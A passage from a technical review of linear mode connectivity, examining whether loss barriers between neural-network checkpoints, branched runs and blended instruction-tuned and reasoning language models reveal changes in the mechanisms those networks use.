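None of these experiments tested whether the paired models use the same mechanism. They show that most of a raw barrier can come from the choice of coordinates, but removing the barrier does not prove that the mechanisms match. A search that minimises the loss on ordinary data could also find coordinates in which two different mechanisms average well, as in the boat example.

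### Alignment between checkpoints of one run

Checkpoints from one run share an initialization, so they need alignment only if units swap roles during training or the internal coordinates change in some other way.

Sharma and colleagues provide indirect evidence that units mostly keep their roles during training. They trained two VGG-16 image classifiers from different starting weights and found an order of units that aligned the two networks at the end of training. They applied this same order to earlier pairs of checkpoints from the two runs. Without alignment, the barrier in classification error between the finished networks was about 70 per cent. With the final order, the barrier was between 3 and 8 per cent at every stage. If many units in one run had traded roles halfway through, without a matching trade in the other, the final order would have been wrong for the earlier checkpoints.

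This evidence has limits. Early in training, both networks make so many errors that averaging their weights can hardly produce a worse network, so a low barrier at that stage is weak evidence. The runs also had no known transition, when units would be most likely to take on new roles.

Theory gives a reason to expect units to stay in place, but only in networks without spare units. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* considers linear networks, which have no activation function, and assumes their weight matrices are invertible. With one hidden layer, the perfect solutions form two separate pieces that differ in the sign of a determinant. Swapping two hidden units reverses the sign, so no zero-loss curve connects a solution to a copy with two units swapped. A network with spare units can avoid this. In the example at the start of this section, the second path is spare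 in checkpoint A, and training could gradually strengthen it while weakening the first.

In transformers, continuous symmetries may be more of a problem. The coordinates inside an attention head can rotate gradually without changing the loss. If they rotate by an angle θ between two checkpoints, averaging the weights multiplies every attention score by cos²(θ/2). A 90-degree rotation therefore halves the scores at the midpoint, even though the head computes the same thing at both checkpoints. Neither of the transformer studies compared checkpoints from a single run, so they don't show how large such rotations are in practice.

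The simplest precaution is to run an alignment method on the two checkpoints. Juneja and colleagues did this with fine-tuned BERT models and found that the neurons were already in the right order. If the method reorders many neurons and the barrier disappears, the barrier came at least partly from the order of the neurons. If the barrier stays, the method may have failed to find the right order. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, weight matching could not align checkpoints from before about epoch 80, even though the reordering found at the end of training aligned them well. The researchers found activation matching more reliable for networks that had not finished training.

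### Barriers in ordinary training

Even without a relocated computation, barriers are common between checkpoints of one run. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, measured test loss at 100 points on the line from each of many checkpoints to the final weights. He repeated this for three random seeds and looked for the largest rise in loss along the line:

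| Network and data | Length of training | Barrier appears at | No barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 steps | about 16 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 steps | about 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 112,590 steps | about 256 | 50,000 |

A small network trained on MNIST had no barrier from any checkpoint. For the other three networks, the loss rose at most slightly along the line from the untrained network, but a barrier appeared within the first 0.25 per cent of training. It lasted until about 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20, 13 per cent for VGG-16 and 44 per cent for ResNet-50.

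Frankle neither looked for nor identified a change of mechanism in these runs. If someone had noticed a jump in some behaviour of ResNet-50 at step 20,000 and compared a checkpoint just before it with the final weights, they would have found a barrier. But they would also have found one from step 10,000 or step 30,000, so the barrier would have been no evidence about the jump.

These results don't refute Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only pairs of models that both have low loss. Many of Frankle's early checkpoints don't have low loss. But many of the checkpoints that researchers might compare across a transition don't either, and the results show that barriers between such pairs are normal over much of training.

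The same results could also mean that early training does change the mechanism and that the barriers reflect that change. A network at step 16 has learned very little, and over the next few thousand steps it acquires most of the features its final answers depend on. On this reading, the mechanism settles at the step where the barriers vanish.

Two of Frankle's findings count against this reading. The untrained network presumably differs most in mechanism from the trained one, yet there was no substantial barrier on the line between them. The MNIST network also had to learn its features from scratch, and it had no barrier at any stage. A defender of this reading could reply that an untrained network's loss is already so high that it has little room to rise, which Frankle mentions as a possible explanation. MNIST may also be too easy for the network to go through several mechanisms.

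Diagnostic data could show which of the two readings is correct. If a network's reliance on each feature stops changing at about the step where the barrier vanishes, and this step differs between VGG-16 and ResNet-20 as Frankle's figures do, the barriers would have tracked a real change. If reliance settles much earlier, or keeps changing after the barrier has vanished, the barriers would not have tracked it. Even if early training does change the mechanism, a barrier between a checkpoint and the final weights could come from any part of the training between them, so it would not show when the mechanism changed.

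### Curved routes

The two-path example also shows how a barrier can arise simply because the run took a curved route between its checkpoints. If every connection on the first path has weight a and every connection on the second has weight b, the margin is a^L + b^L, so a run can keep it at exactly 10 by letting b rise as a falls. With L = 4, every weight is at 84 per cent of its full value when each path contributes half of the margin. At the midpoint of the straight line between the checkpoints, every weight is at only half of its full value, and the loss is 0.25. The run goes around this region, so its loss never rises.

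For a checkpoint saved when the two paths contribute equally, the barrier to either A or B is only about 0.0006. Closely spaced checkpoints would have almost no barrier between them, while the barrier between the first and last would be about 400 times as high, although the function is the same at all of these points. On ordinary data, the route and the barriers would be the same even if the second path carried a new mechanism.

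Measurements of real training fit this picture. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) calculated the training loss at 10 points on the line between the weights before and after each update of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples for each step. They counted a barrier only if the loss rose above its value at both ends of the line. For two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-56, they found no barriers in the 450 updates of the first epoch, and none in the tenth. In the hundredth, they found 13 for VGG-11 and 23 for ResNet-56, at most about 5 per cent of updates. They report that the late barriers for VGG-11 were small compared with the loss.

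On most lines, the loss dipped in the middle. Xing and colleagues conclude that SGD bounces between the walls of a valley, above its floor. The lowest loss rose and fell from one line to the next, which they interpret as barriers along the floor that SGD passes over without climbing. They contrast this with earlier claims that SGD makes progress by crossing barriers.

Frankle used different networks and training settings, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. But together they suggest that training can run for thousands of steps without a significant barrier between consecutive steps, and still end with a large barrier between the final point and an early checkpoint.

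A change in the learning rate can have a similar effect. Gotmare and colleagues trained VGG-16 with a cyclical schedule, in which the learning rate falls smoothly from 0.05 to almost zero and then jumps back up. They compared the checkpoints at the ends of three cycles, at epochs 30, 70 and 150. The training loss rose well above its value at either endpoint on the line from epoch 30 to epoch 150, and also on the line from epoch 70 to epoch 150. Their run with stepwise reductions, described earlier, used the same kind of network and the same data but had no barriers, so the schedule alone may account for the difference.

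For each pair of checkpoints from the cyclical run, they also found a path with a single bend along which training loss stayed low. They doubt that the checkpoints at epochs 70 and 150 lie in different basins, although they do not use the strict straight-line definition of a basin. Between these two checkpoints, the networks with higher training loss had *lower* validation loss than either endpoint, so it would be odd to describe them as a failed mixture of two incompatible mechanisms.

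Vlaar and Frankle found another sign that a barrier need not hinder training. Some of their ResNet-18 runs had a barrier on the line between the untrained and trained weights. When they started from the weights at the top of this barrier and trained as usual, the network learned faster than the original had, reached a higher test accuracy, and had no barrier between its new starting point and final weights.

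### Comparing with checkpoints away from the transition

The simplest controls for a barrier across a transition are pairs of checkpoints from elsewhere in the run, the same number of steps apart. If the transition lies between steps 20,000 and 22,000, the control pairs could be 16,000 and 18,000, 18,000 and 20,000, and 22,000 and 24,000. Controls from only one side could mislead, because Frankle's barriers grew and then vanished during training, with no known transition. The learning rate should also be the same for every pair, or at least follow the same pattern.

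Equal numbers of steps do not guarantee equal distances, since the weights may move faster during a transition. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derive an approximate formula that shows why distance matters. They consider two networks that branched from one run and then trained to convergence. If d is the distance between them and h is the average curvature of the loss at the two ends, in the direction of the line, the height of the barrier at the midpoint is roughly

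hd²/8

Doubling the distance would therefore quadruple the barrier, even if the curvature stayed the same. In experiments with image classifiers, the full version of this formula predicted barriers of about the size measured.

As a made-up example, suppose the checkpoints around a transition are 12 units apart with a barrier of 0.90, and a control pair is 6 units apart with a barrier of 0.20. The first barrier is 4.5 times as high, but the squared distance between its checkpoints is 4 times as large. The barrier per unit of squared distance is 0.0063 across the transition and 0.0056 in the control, so distance accounts for nearly all of the difference in barrier height.

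If the weights moved further because a new mechanism was forming, dividing by squared distance would also hide part of the evidence for it. Both the raw and the corrected figures are therefore worth reporting.

The formula cannot replace control pairs, because it assumes that the loss is at a minimum at both ends. Checkpoints from the middle of training usually don't meet this condition, so the formula can get the sign wrong. For two points on opposite walls of a simple bowl-shaped valley, the loss at the midpoint is below the chord by hd²/8. Vlaar and Frankle also found that the distance between a network's initial and final weights did not reliably predict whether the loss would rise on the line between them. Control pairs avoid this problem because the barriers measured on them already reflect the run's actual curvature and gradients.

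If the barrier across the transition is higher than the barriers between control pairs a similar distance apart, that would show that the weights moved unusually during the transition. Many units swapping positions in a short time could still produce this result, so the experimenter would also have to align the units in every pair of checkpoints, including the controls, before comparing barriers. A further control is to use runs with the same settings in which the transition comes much later or not at all. If the barriers between the same steps are equally high in those runs, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the learning-rate schedule.

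## Why a mechanism can change without a barrier

Barriers can appear when the mechanism has stayed the same, and the opposite error is also possible. A model with only two weights is enough to show this. It predicts

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and in every training example the two features are equal to each other and to the correct answer. Model A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first feature. Model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. At position s on the line between them, the weights are (1 − s, s). If both features equal x, the prediction is (1 − s)x + sx = x, so every mixture of A and B fits the training data perfectly.

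To tell the models apart, we need an example in which the features disagree, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The prediction is then 1 − 2s. The table gives the squared error on this example, assuming that the first feature is right and the correct answer is 1:

| s | Prediction for (1, 1) | Training loss | Prediction for (1, −1) | Diagnostic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
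| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The diagnostic loss rises from 0 to 4, but there is no barrier on the diagnostic data either, because the loss, 4s², never exceeds the chord, 4s. The sign of a different mechanism here is the difference in diagnostic loss between the two endpoints, which one can measure without interpolating between them.

The loss along the rest of the path is useful when the endpoints have the same loss. If neither feature gives the correct answer, which is 0, A and B both have a diagnostic loss of 1, while the model halfway between them has a loss of 0. This dip shows that A and B make different errors, which cancel when their weights are averaged.

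### Why Lubana and colleagues do not claim the converse

The same reasoning applies to any linear model. Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of y = Wx can be interpolated without a barrier, whatever mechanisms they use. If two weight matrices both give the right answer for every training input, so does any weighted average of them. This is why they conjecture only that a barrier implies different mechanisms.

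They regard such exceptions as mostly theoretical. They argue that when several equally complex attributes predict the label, gradient descent tends towards a solution that uses all of them, so two models trained on those data would not rely on different attributes.

The two-weight model behaves this way. Both weights receive the same gradient, so a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½). A copy trained on data in which the second feature is random noise ends at (1, 0) instead. This copy also fits the original data perfectly, and there is no barrier between the two models on those data. Changing the second feature affects only the first model's predictions, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar by Lubana and colleagues' definition. Their argument rules out models that each ignore a different feature, but not this pair.

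The same change can happen within a single run. Suppose the run starts at (1, 0) and continues on data in which the features always agree, with a small penalty on w₁² + w₂². The training loss is the same whichever feature the model uses, but w₁² + w₂² is 1 at (1, 0) and ½ at (½, ½). The weights therefore move towards (½, ½), and the model comes to depend on the second feature as well, while its training loss stays close to zero.

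### Adding a new mechanism beside an old one

Lubana and colleagues add the condition that the two mechanisms in these exceptions should be similarly complex. For example, both might use attributes that separate the classes with a single threshold. This condition comes from their theorem about one-hidden-layer networks, which has the problems described earlier and also assumes a fixed output layer.

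If the output layer can change, a network can switch between mechanisms of very different complexity without a barrier. Suppose a network contains a simple subnetwork g and a complex one h, and its output is

a·g(x) + b·h(x)

If both subnetworks give the right answers on the training data, moving (a, b) from (1, 0) to (0, 1) repeats the two-feature example, with g and h in place of the features. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of a network's output scores, so changing only the weights of a linear output layer cannot produce a chord-based barrier on any dataset.

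A new mechanism could therefore take over in three stages:

1. The new subnetwork forms while its output weight is close to zero, so it barely affects the answers.
2. Its output weight grows and that of the old subnetwork shrinks.
3. The old subnetwork, which now has little effect, decays.

A line that spans only the second stage has no barrier. A line from before the first stage to after the third may have one, because it also averages the weights inside the subnetworks. In the previous section's example, with two paths of four connections each, the barrier was about 0.25. If the first three connections of both paths were at full strength in both checkpoints and only the last ones differed, the margin would be 10(1 − s) + 10s = 10 along the whole line, and there would be no barrier. The endpoints compute the same functions in both versions, so the difference in the barrier comes entirely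 from connections that don't affect the endpoints' answers.

Trained networks can behave in a similar way. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) compared the internal features of linearly connected networks with those of their weight averages. In almost all layers, the averaged network's features were approximately the average of the two originals' features. If this also holds for the output scores, convexity again rules out any large barrier. The two networks can have different features, as long as averaging their weights approximately averages those features. However, the finding concerns networks already known to be connected, so it doesn't fully explain why some pairs are connected and others are not.

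Based on the complexity condition, Lubana and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning must cross a loss barrier to replace a shortcut with a mechanism of different complexity. But, as explained earlier, a run could change its mechanism along a low-loss curve instead.

### Testing the converse with diagnostic data

In Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments with planted cues, the converse held, since networks with no barrier between them also responded alike to the altered images. This is weak support, because the cues were far simpler than the objects, and the complexity condition predicts a barrier between mechanisms that differ this much in complexity. A better test would be to train one network on each of two equally easy cues and measure the barrier between the networks on images that contain both cues.

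A mechanism may also change partially without a barrier. In Lubana and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods, 90 per cent of the original training images for some networks contained a cue. When the cue was misleading, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.3 per cent after fine-tuning at a small learning rate and 49.6 per cent at a medium one. When only the cue was informative, accuracy was 90.7 and 46.6 per cent respectively. The medium rate therefore greatly reduced reliance on the cue without removing it. The comparison reports accuracies for these networks but not barriers. Measuring the loss along the line from each one back to the original network would show whether such a large shift can happen without a barrier.

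Such a test works only if the diagnostic data isolate a feature. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied lines from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to nine versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. It measured accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs unusually hard for classifiers. On some lines, a mixture of the two models was more accurate than the original CLIP, while on others no mixture was.

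The fine-tuned versions therefore differ in ways that affect their performance on unusual images, but ImageNet-A doesn't test features separately, so the curves don't identify a mechanism. The paper also measures barriers relative to the loss of the original CLIP alone, so a steady rise towards a worse endpoint would count as a barrier, though it wouldn't under the chord-based definition.

### Different models in a single basin

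*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tests how much models can differ when they all lie in one basin. It uses *ensembles*, groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble is more accurate than its members only if the members make different mistakes, so the gain in accuracy is a rough sign of how much they differ.

*Joint connectivity* tests whether an ensemble lies in one basin. The weights of all its members are averaged in random proportions, and the members' accuracies, averaged in the same proportions, are subtracted from the accuracy of the resulting network. The difference is near zero or positive if the averaged networks work, and strongly negative if they fail. This test is stricter than testing pairs because it includes mixtures of all the members.

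The researchers built single-basin ensembles by training several copies from one partly trained network, which kept the copies connected. In one version, each copy also learned to imitate the predictions of a network from a different basin, a technique called *distillation*. These are the results for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100, with accuracy in per cent:

| Ensemble | Joint connectivity | Average member | Ensemble | Improvement |
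|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | −68.16 | 73.44 | 78.15 | 4.71 |
| Separate runs with distillation | −69.03 | 75.20 | 78.42 | 3.22 |
| One basin | 0.86 | 73.53 | 75.92 | 2.39 |
| One basin with distillation | 0.39 | 75.33 | 77.56 | 2.23 |

Neither single-basin ensemble had an accuracy barrier between its members, yet averaging their predictions still raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. The members must therefore have given different answers on some images, so one basin can hold functionally different models.

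Lion and colleagues go further and conclude that distillation largely recovers, within one basin, the diversity of separate runs. They argue that a general benefit of distillation is unlikely to explain the result, because distillation raised the single-basin ensemble's accuracy by 1.64 points but raised the accuracy of the ensemble of separate runs by only 0.27. However, the average member of the single-basin ensemble improved by 1.80 points, slightly more than the ensemble did. By this measure, distillation made the members better but no more usefully different from one another. They also measured disagreement directly and found that it fell as connectivity rose.

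Reordering a network's units does not change its function. If reordering had brought five separately trained networks into one basin, the result would have been more decisive, because the networks would have kept all their differences. But joint connectivity on CIFAR-100 improved only to −44.89 when the researchers aligned each network with a single reference network, and to −41.02 when they aligned all five together.

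These experiments show that the networks behave differently, but not whether their mechanisms differ. Two classifiers that use the same features with slightly different strengths will disagree about borderline images. The diversity measures compare only predictions on ordinary test images, so they can't distinguish this from a case in which one network relies on shape and another on background. Running the same ensembles on images with planted cues would test this directly.

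### Blending instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Language models show a more striking change in behaviour along a straight line. Some developers release a model in two versions, an *instruction-tuned* one that answers fairly directly and a *reasoning* one that first writes out a long chain of thought. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, averaged the weights of two such pairs and tested the mixtures on five sets of mathematics problems. One pair was two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and the other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it.

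In this table, s is the share of the reasoning model, and all other figures are percentages. The rows on reasoning give the share of responses that contain the marker with which the reasoning models open their chain of thought:

| | s = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | 78.4 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, responses with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
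| Second pair, average accuracy | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| Second pair, responses with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 18 | 79 | 100 |
| Second pair, accuracy on AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy is never more than about 0.3 points below the chord, and at s = 0.7 it is higher than at either endpoint. The second pair's average is above the chord at every intermediate point. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, is nearly 12 points below the chord at the midpoint, though no lower than at the worse endpoint. With so few problems, this is only weak evidence of a barrier.

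Yang and colleagues infer that the Qwen3-4B versions are linearly connected and in the same basin because the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.99 in every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 can still be 14 per cent of that length apart, and whether the loss rises between them depends on the curvature of the loss landscape. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the versions are connected. A low barrier would also be unsurprising if both versions descend from one base model, since shared early training is one of the settings in which *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* predicts linear connectivity.

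The two versions behave very differently. The reasoning version writes intermediate results that it can use in later steps, and the instruction-tuned version does this much less. In everyday language these are different methods, but they aren't clearly different mechanisms in either sense used here, because Yang and colleagues did not test which features of a problem each version depends on or trace the circuits that produce the answers.

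A small internal difference could produce most of the change. Suppose the score for writing the opening marker, relative to the alternatives, rises linearly from −10 in the instruction-tuned version to +10 in the reasoning version. The probability of writing the marker is then about 2 per cent at s = 0.3, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 98 per cent at 0.7, which is close to the pattern for Qwen3-4B. Everything the model writes after the marker depends on it, so a modest shift in one score could turn short answers into long ones. Both versions might already contain the circuits for both kinds of answer.

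Yang and colleagues examined activations for the marker in the Qwen3-4B mixtures on 50 problems. The activations' positions along their direction of greatest variation had a correlation of 0.974 with s, which the researchers interpret as a gradual transition. But activations change continuously when weights do, so we would expect a close correlation whether or not the endpoints share a mechanism.

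### Whether a missing barrier shows gradual change

A defender of the barrier test could reply that a smooth blend is what gradual change means. On this view, the absence of a barrier shows that the change was not abrupt, but it doesn't show whether the later mechanism is new.

The two-feature example shows that the second half of this reply is right, but the first half is wrong because position on the line doesn't correspond to training time. The line between the checkpoints at (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the same whether the run went from one to the other in one large step or in ten thousand small ones.

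Behaviour can also change sharply along a line that has no barrier. In the two-feature example, the prediction for (1, −1) changes sign at the midpoint, so a classifier that used only the sign would switch its answer there. Between s = 0.3 and s = 0.7, the Qwen3-4B mixtures go from never writing out their reasoning to always doing so. *OckBench* (2025) blended versions of the same model and found that stable reasoning starts at about s = 0.6. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) describes a "phase transition" in reasoning ability along such paths.

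*The Thinking Spectrum* also proposes that the mixtures approximate the checkpoints that training would pass through between the direct model and the reasoning model. If so, a jump along the line would correspond to a jump during training, and an abrupt change could occur without a barrier. This is a hypothesis based on an analogy between the two kinds of curve. Comparing the mixtures with real intermediate checkpoints on the same problems would test it.

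A missing barrier shows that the run could have reached the later checkpoint in a straight line without passing through worse performance. Whether the later mechanism is new depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined. If both subnetworks already exist and only their output weights change, the network comes to rely on different features, which is a change of mechanism if mechanisms are defined by features. If they are defined by circuits, only the contribution of each existing circuit has changed, and the circuit the network now relies on may have formed thousands of steps earlier. Diagnostic tests on checkpoints saved throughout the run can show when the network's reliance changed, but finding when the circuit formed requires looking inside the network.

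## Branching a run to find when its outcome is settled

Barriers can also help with another question of timing, which is when a run becomes committed to the basin where it ends. The *branching test*, also called *instability analysis*, restarts training twice from the same checkpoint and compares the results. Frankle and colleagues describe it in these steps:

1. Train a network for k steps and save its weights.
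2. Make two copies and train both to the end, showing each copy the training examples in a different random order and with different random alterations.
3. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks.
4. Repeat for other values of k.

If there is a barrier, chance events after step k can still send the run to different basins. The network is *stable* at step k if there is no barrier.

Branching compares two networks trained separately from the same checkpoint at step k, rather than an earlier and a later checkpoint from one run. The weights at step k are not at either end of the line between the two networks, so the test doesn't show whether the mechanism at step k resembles the final one.

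Branching avoids some of the problems of comparing checkpoints. Both endpoints are finished networks with low and similar losses, so the choice of baseline matters little and Lubana and colleagues' conjecture can apply to them. The copies also share their first k steps, which makes it less likely that their units are ordered differently.

### When image classifiers become stable

Frankle and colleagues tested five image classifiers with their cutoff of 2 per cent in error, which matches the small rises that earlier researchers had found along curved paths. On test data, the networks became stable at these points:

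| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies branched at the very start, averaging them gave a network no better than guessing in every case except LeNet.

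For VGG-16, this test and a comparison of checkpoints gave very different results. The network was stable from step 1,000, but Frankle found a barrier between the end of the same run and its checkpoints from before about step 8,000. Together, these results suggest that the run's final basin was determined thousands of steps before the run entered it. The comparison is rough because the branching test used error with a 2 per cent tolerance, while the other measurements used loss.

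Barriers between branches could also shrink just because copies that branch later have less time to separate, and copies that branch at the last step are identical. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at the branching point and trained each pair of copies for the full number of steps from there. For both networks they tried, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones.

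Shapira's *Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories* independently varied how many steps copies of a network shared before branching and how many they trained separately afterwards. With few shared steps, the barrier grew as the copies trained apart, but with enough of them, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it stayed low however long the separate training lasted. Two copies of a CIFAR-10 network that branched at about 50 per cent accuracy were still linearly connected after both had reached about 70 per cent, so the network had become stable well before it finished learning.

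Stability was also related to how well a network could learn with most of its weights removed. Frankle and colleagues trained networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values at an early step and trained again. These sparse networks matched the accuracy of the full network only when they were stable. For example, a ResNet-20 that kept 16.8 per cent of its weights, reset to their initial values, was unstable and was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network.

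Fort and colleagues ran similar branching experiments in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (2020). According to *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025), Fort's group also found an early period of instability, after which an approximation linear in the weights describes training well. This may explain the missing barriers. If the output scores were exactly linear in all the weights, there could be no chord-based barrier, just as there is none when only a linear output layer changes.

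### Perturbations as small as one weight

Different data orders push two copies of a network apart throughout training, so a barrier between them does not show which part of the noise mattered. To isolate the effect of a single disturbance, Kwok and colleagues copied a network at a chosen step and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, so any difference at the end must come from that change.

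They used two kinds of change. One simulates an extra training step on a random batch of examples, and the other adds random noise to the weights. They measured the size of each change relative to the scale of the network's starting weights.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, a change of 0.01 per cent at the start reliably produced a large barrier in training loss. Altering a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect after 125 steps, or 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, of about 10 per cent, still produced a barrier.

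Whether a network is stable therefore depends on the size of the disturbance. Frankle and colleagues' figures show when ordinary training noise stops mattering, but a larger disturbance can still redirect the run after that. The direction of the disturbance can matter too. At the start of training, random noise and a simulated training step both produced high barriers, but later the network was more stable to random noise than to the simulated step.

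These results also show that we may learn little from a barrier between branches about what caused it. A change to one weight at the start can contain almost no information about how to classify images, so training must have amplified the change until the copies ended in different basins.

Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies come to differ in function, not just in the order of their units. Their main evidence is that weight matching did not reduce the barriers at all, although in earlier studies it had reduced barriers between networks with different starting weights. A comparison in the same study with separately started networks of the same width would strengthen this argument. Because the copies share starting weights, weight matching might also tend to leave units in place even if some have exchanged roles.

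*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) provides a second piece of evidence, which does not depend on the order of the units. It measures whether examples with similar internal values in one network also have similar internal values in the other. In the last block of the network, copies with higher barriers between them tended to be less similar. Copies with no barrier still differed somewhat. Kwok and colleagues think this is because connected networks can perform differently on individual examples.

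### Learning rate, depth and task

How soon a network becomes stable depends heavily on the training settings. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) branched networks only at the start of training, beginning with the simplest models. The table shows the barrier in test error, in percentage points, for linear networks trained on MNIST in batches of 1,024, using either SGD with momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

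| Layers | SGD, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

All the networks in the table were more than 90 per cent accurate. With four layers, raising Adam's learning rate fivefold increased the barrier from almost zero to nearly 48 points.

The eight-layer result matters for inferring mechanisms from barriers. Without activation functions, the layers multiply together into a single matrix, so each network scores a digit by a weighted sum of the pixels, as a one-layer network does. Multiplying out each copy's layers and averaging the two resulting matrices could not produce a chord-based barrier in loss, because the loss is convex in that single matrix. The copies may weight the pixels differently, but that difference alone cannot produce the barrier, which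 comes from how each copy divides its calculation among its layers.

In networks with an activation function, depth also increased the barriers, but networks with one hidden layer remained well connected under SGD. With Adam at the higher learning rate, a network with one hidden layer had a test barrier of 2.86 points. Adding a *warm-up*, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, reduced the barrier to 0.23 points. Harder datasets produced larger barriers relative to the networks' accuracy.

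Altıntaş and colleagues also varied how the hidden layer was wired. Connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image preserved connectivity, but making units at different positions share weights, as convolutional networks do, weakened it.

Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger networks. Longer warm-up and larger batches made ResNets more stable, while Adam and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) made them less stable. A shallow, wide network was the most stable of the settings they compared. Adding a longer warm-up reduced barriers further, but did not remove them for changes made at the start.

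Unlike the other study, Altıntaş and colleagues report that batch size and weight decay made no significant difference, perhaps because they used much simpler networks. The step at which a run becomes stable depends on the network, data and settings, so two runs may become stable at different steps only because their warm-up differs.

### Fine-tuning language models

Kwok and colleagues used pre-trained language models as branching points and found exceptions to Qin and colleagues' result that longer pre-training made fine-tuned copies better connected.

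Researchers fine-tuned pairs of copies of BERT, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, on five language tasks and perturbed one copy in each pair. Perturbations early in fine-tuning led to larger barriers than later ones, as they had in image classifiers. But longer pre-training did not consistently increase stability. The fully pre-trained model had the largest barriers on two of the tasks: QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another.

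The fully pre-trained model was also the most accurate after fine-tuning on both tasks. On QNLI, it reached 91 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the version with the least pre-training. A model pre-trained for longer can therefore be better at a task even though its final weights are less predictable. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the longer-trained model may have overfitted its pre-training data and become brittle. They found that longer pre-training could also reduce stability in a newer language model, the version of OLMo with about a billion weights, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

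In image classifiers, copies that ended further apart had higher barriers between them, following a fairly regular curve, but in fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier height had little or no correlation. The formula that ties a barrier to squared distance may therefore be a poor guide for language models, since the curvature between copies can vary so much.

### One row of text in pre-training

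In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested how much a single training example changes a language model trained from scratch. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and trained each model for 9,536 steps. At step 200, just as the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch with a row containing a 194-token passage (a token is a word or part of a word). An otherwise identical model, the *twin*, received the original row.

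With each of eight random seeds, they trained a twin and three altered models. One altered model saw a fluent passage about a person who appears in the training data, one saw a similar passage about an invented person, and one saw random characters. Each model and its twin had identical weights up to step 199 and saw the same data after step 200. The researchers then measured the barrier in held-out loss at 21 points on the line between the finished models, using the chord as the baseline:

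| Pair of models | Average barrier | Average distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent passage, real person, and twin | 0.146 | 233 |
| Fluent passage, invented person, and twin | 0.153 | 237 |
| Random characters and twin | 0.145 | 235 |
| Twins with different seeds | 4.930 | 533 |

Changing one row moved the final weights 44 per cent as far as changing the seed did, but the barrier was only 3 per cent as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that the new row moved the model within its basin.

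That conclusion depends on how small a barrier must be to count as zero. At a barrier of 0.148, the average for all three conditions, the averaged model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 14 per cent lower than the chord implies. None of the 24 barriers was below 0.11. Under a strict definition, the twins are in separate basins, although the barrier between them is low.

The comparison with different seeds can also mislead, because models from different seeds have different internal coordinates. Speck and Shepard's measurements suggest that this accounts for much of the difference between such models. When activations were compared unit by unit, the typical similarity was almost zero between seeds and at least 0.82 between an altered model and its twin. The gap was much smaller in CKA similarity, where 1 means a perfect match. CKA was between 0.88 and 0.99 for different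 seeds, depending on the layer, and between 0.94 and 1.00 for altered models and their twins.

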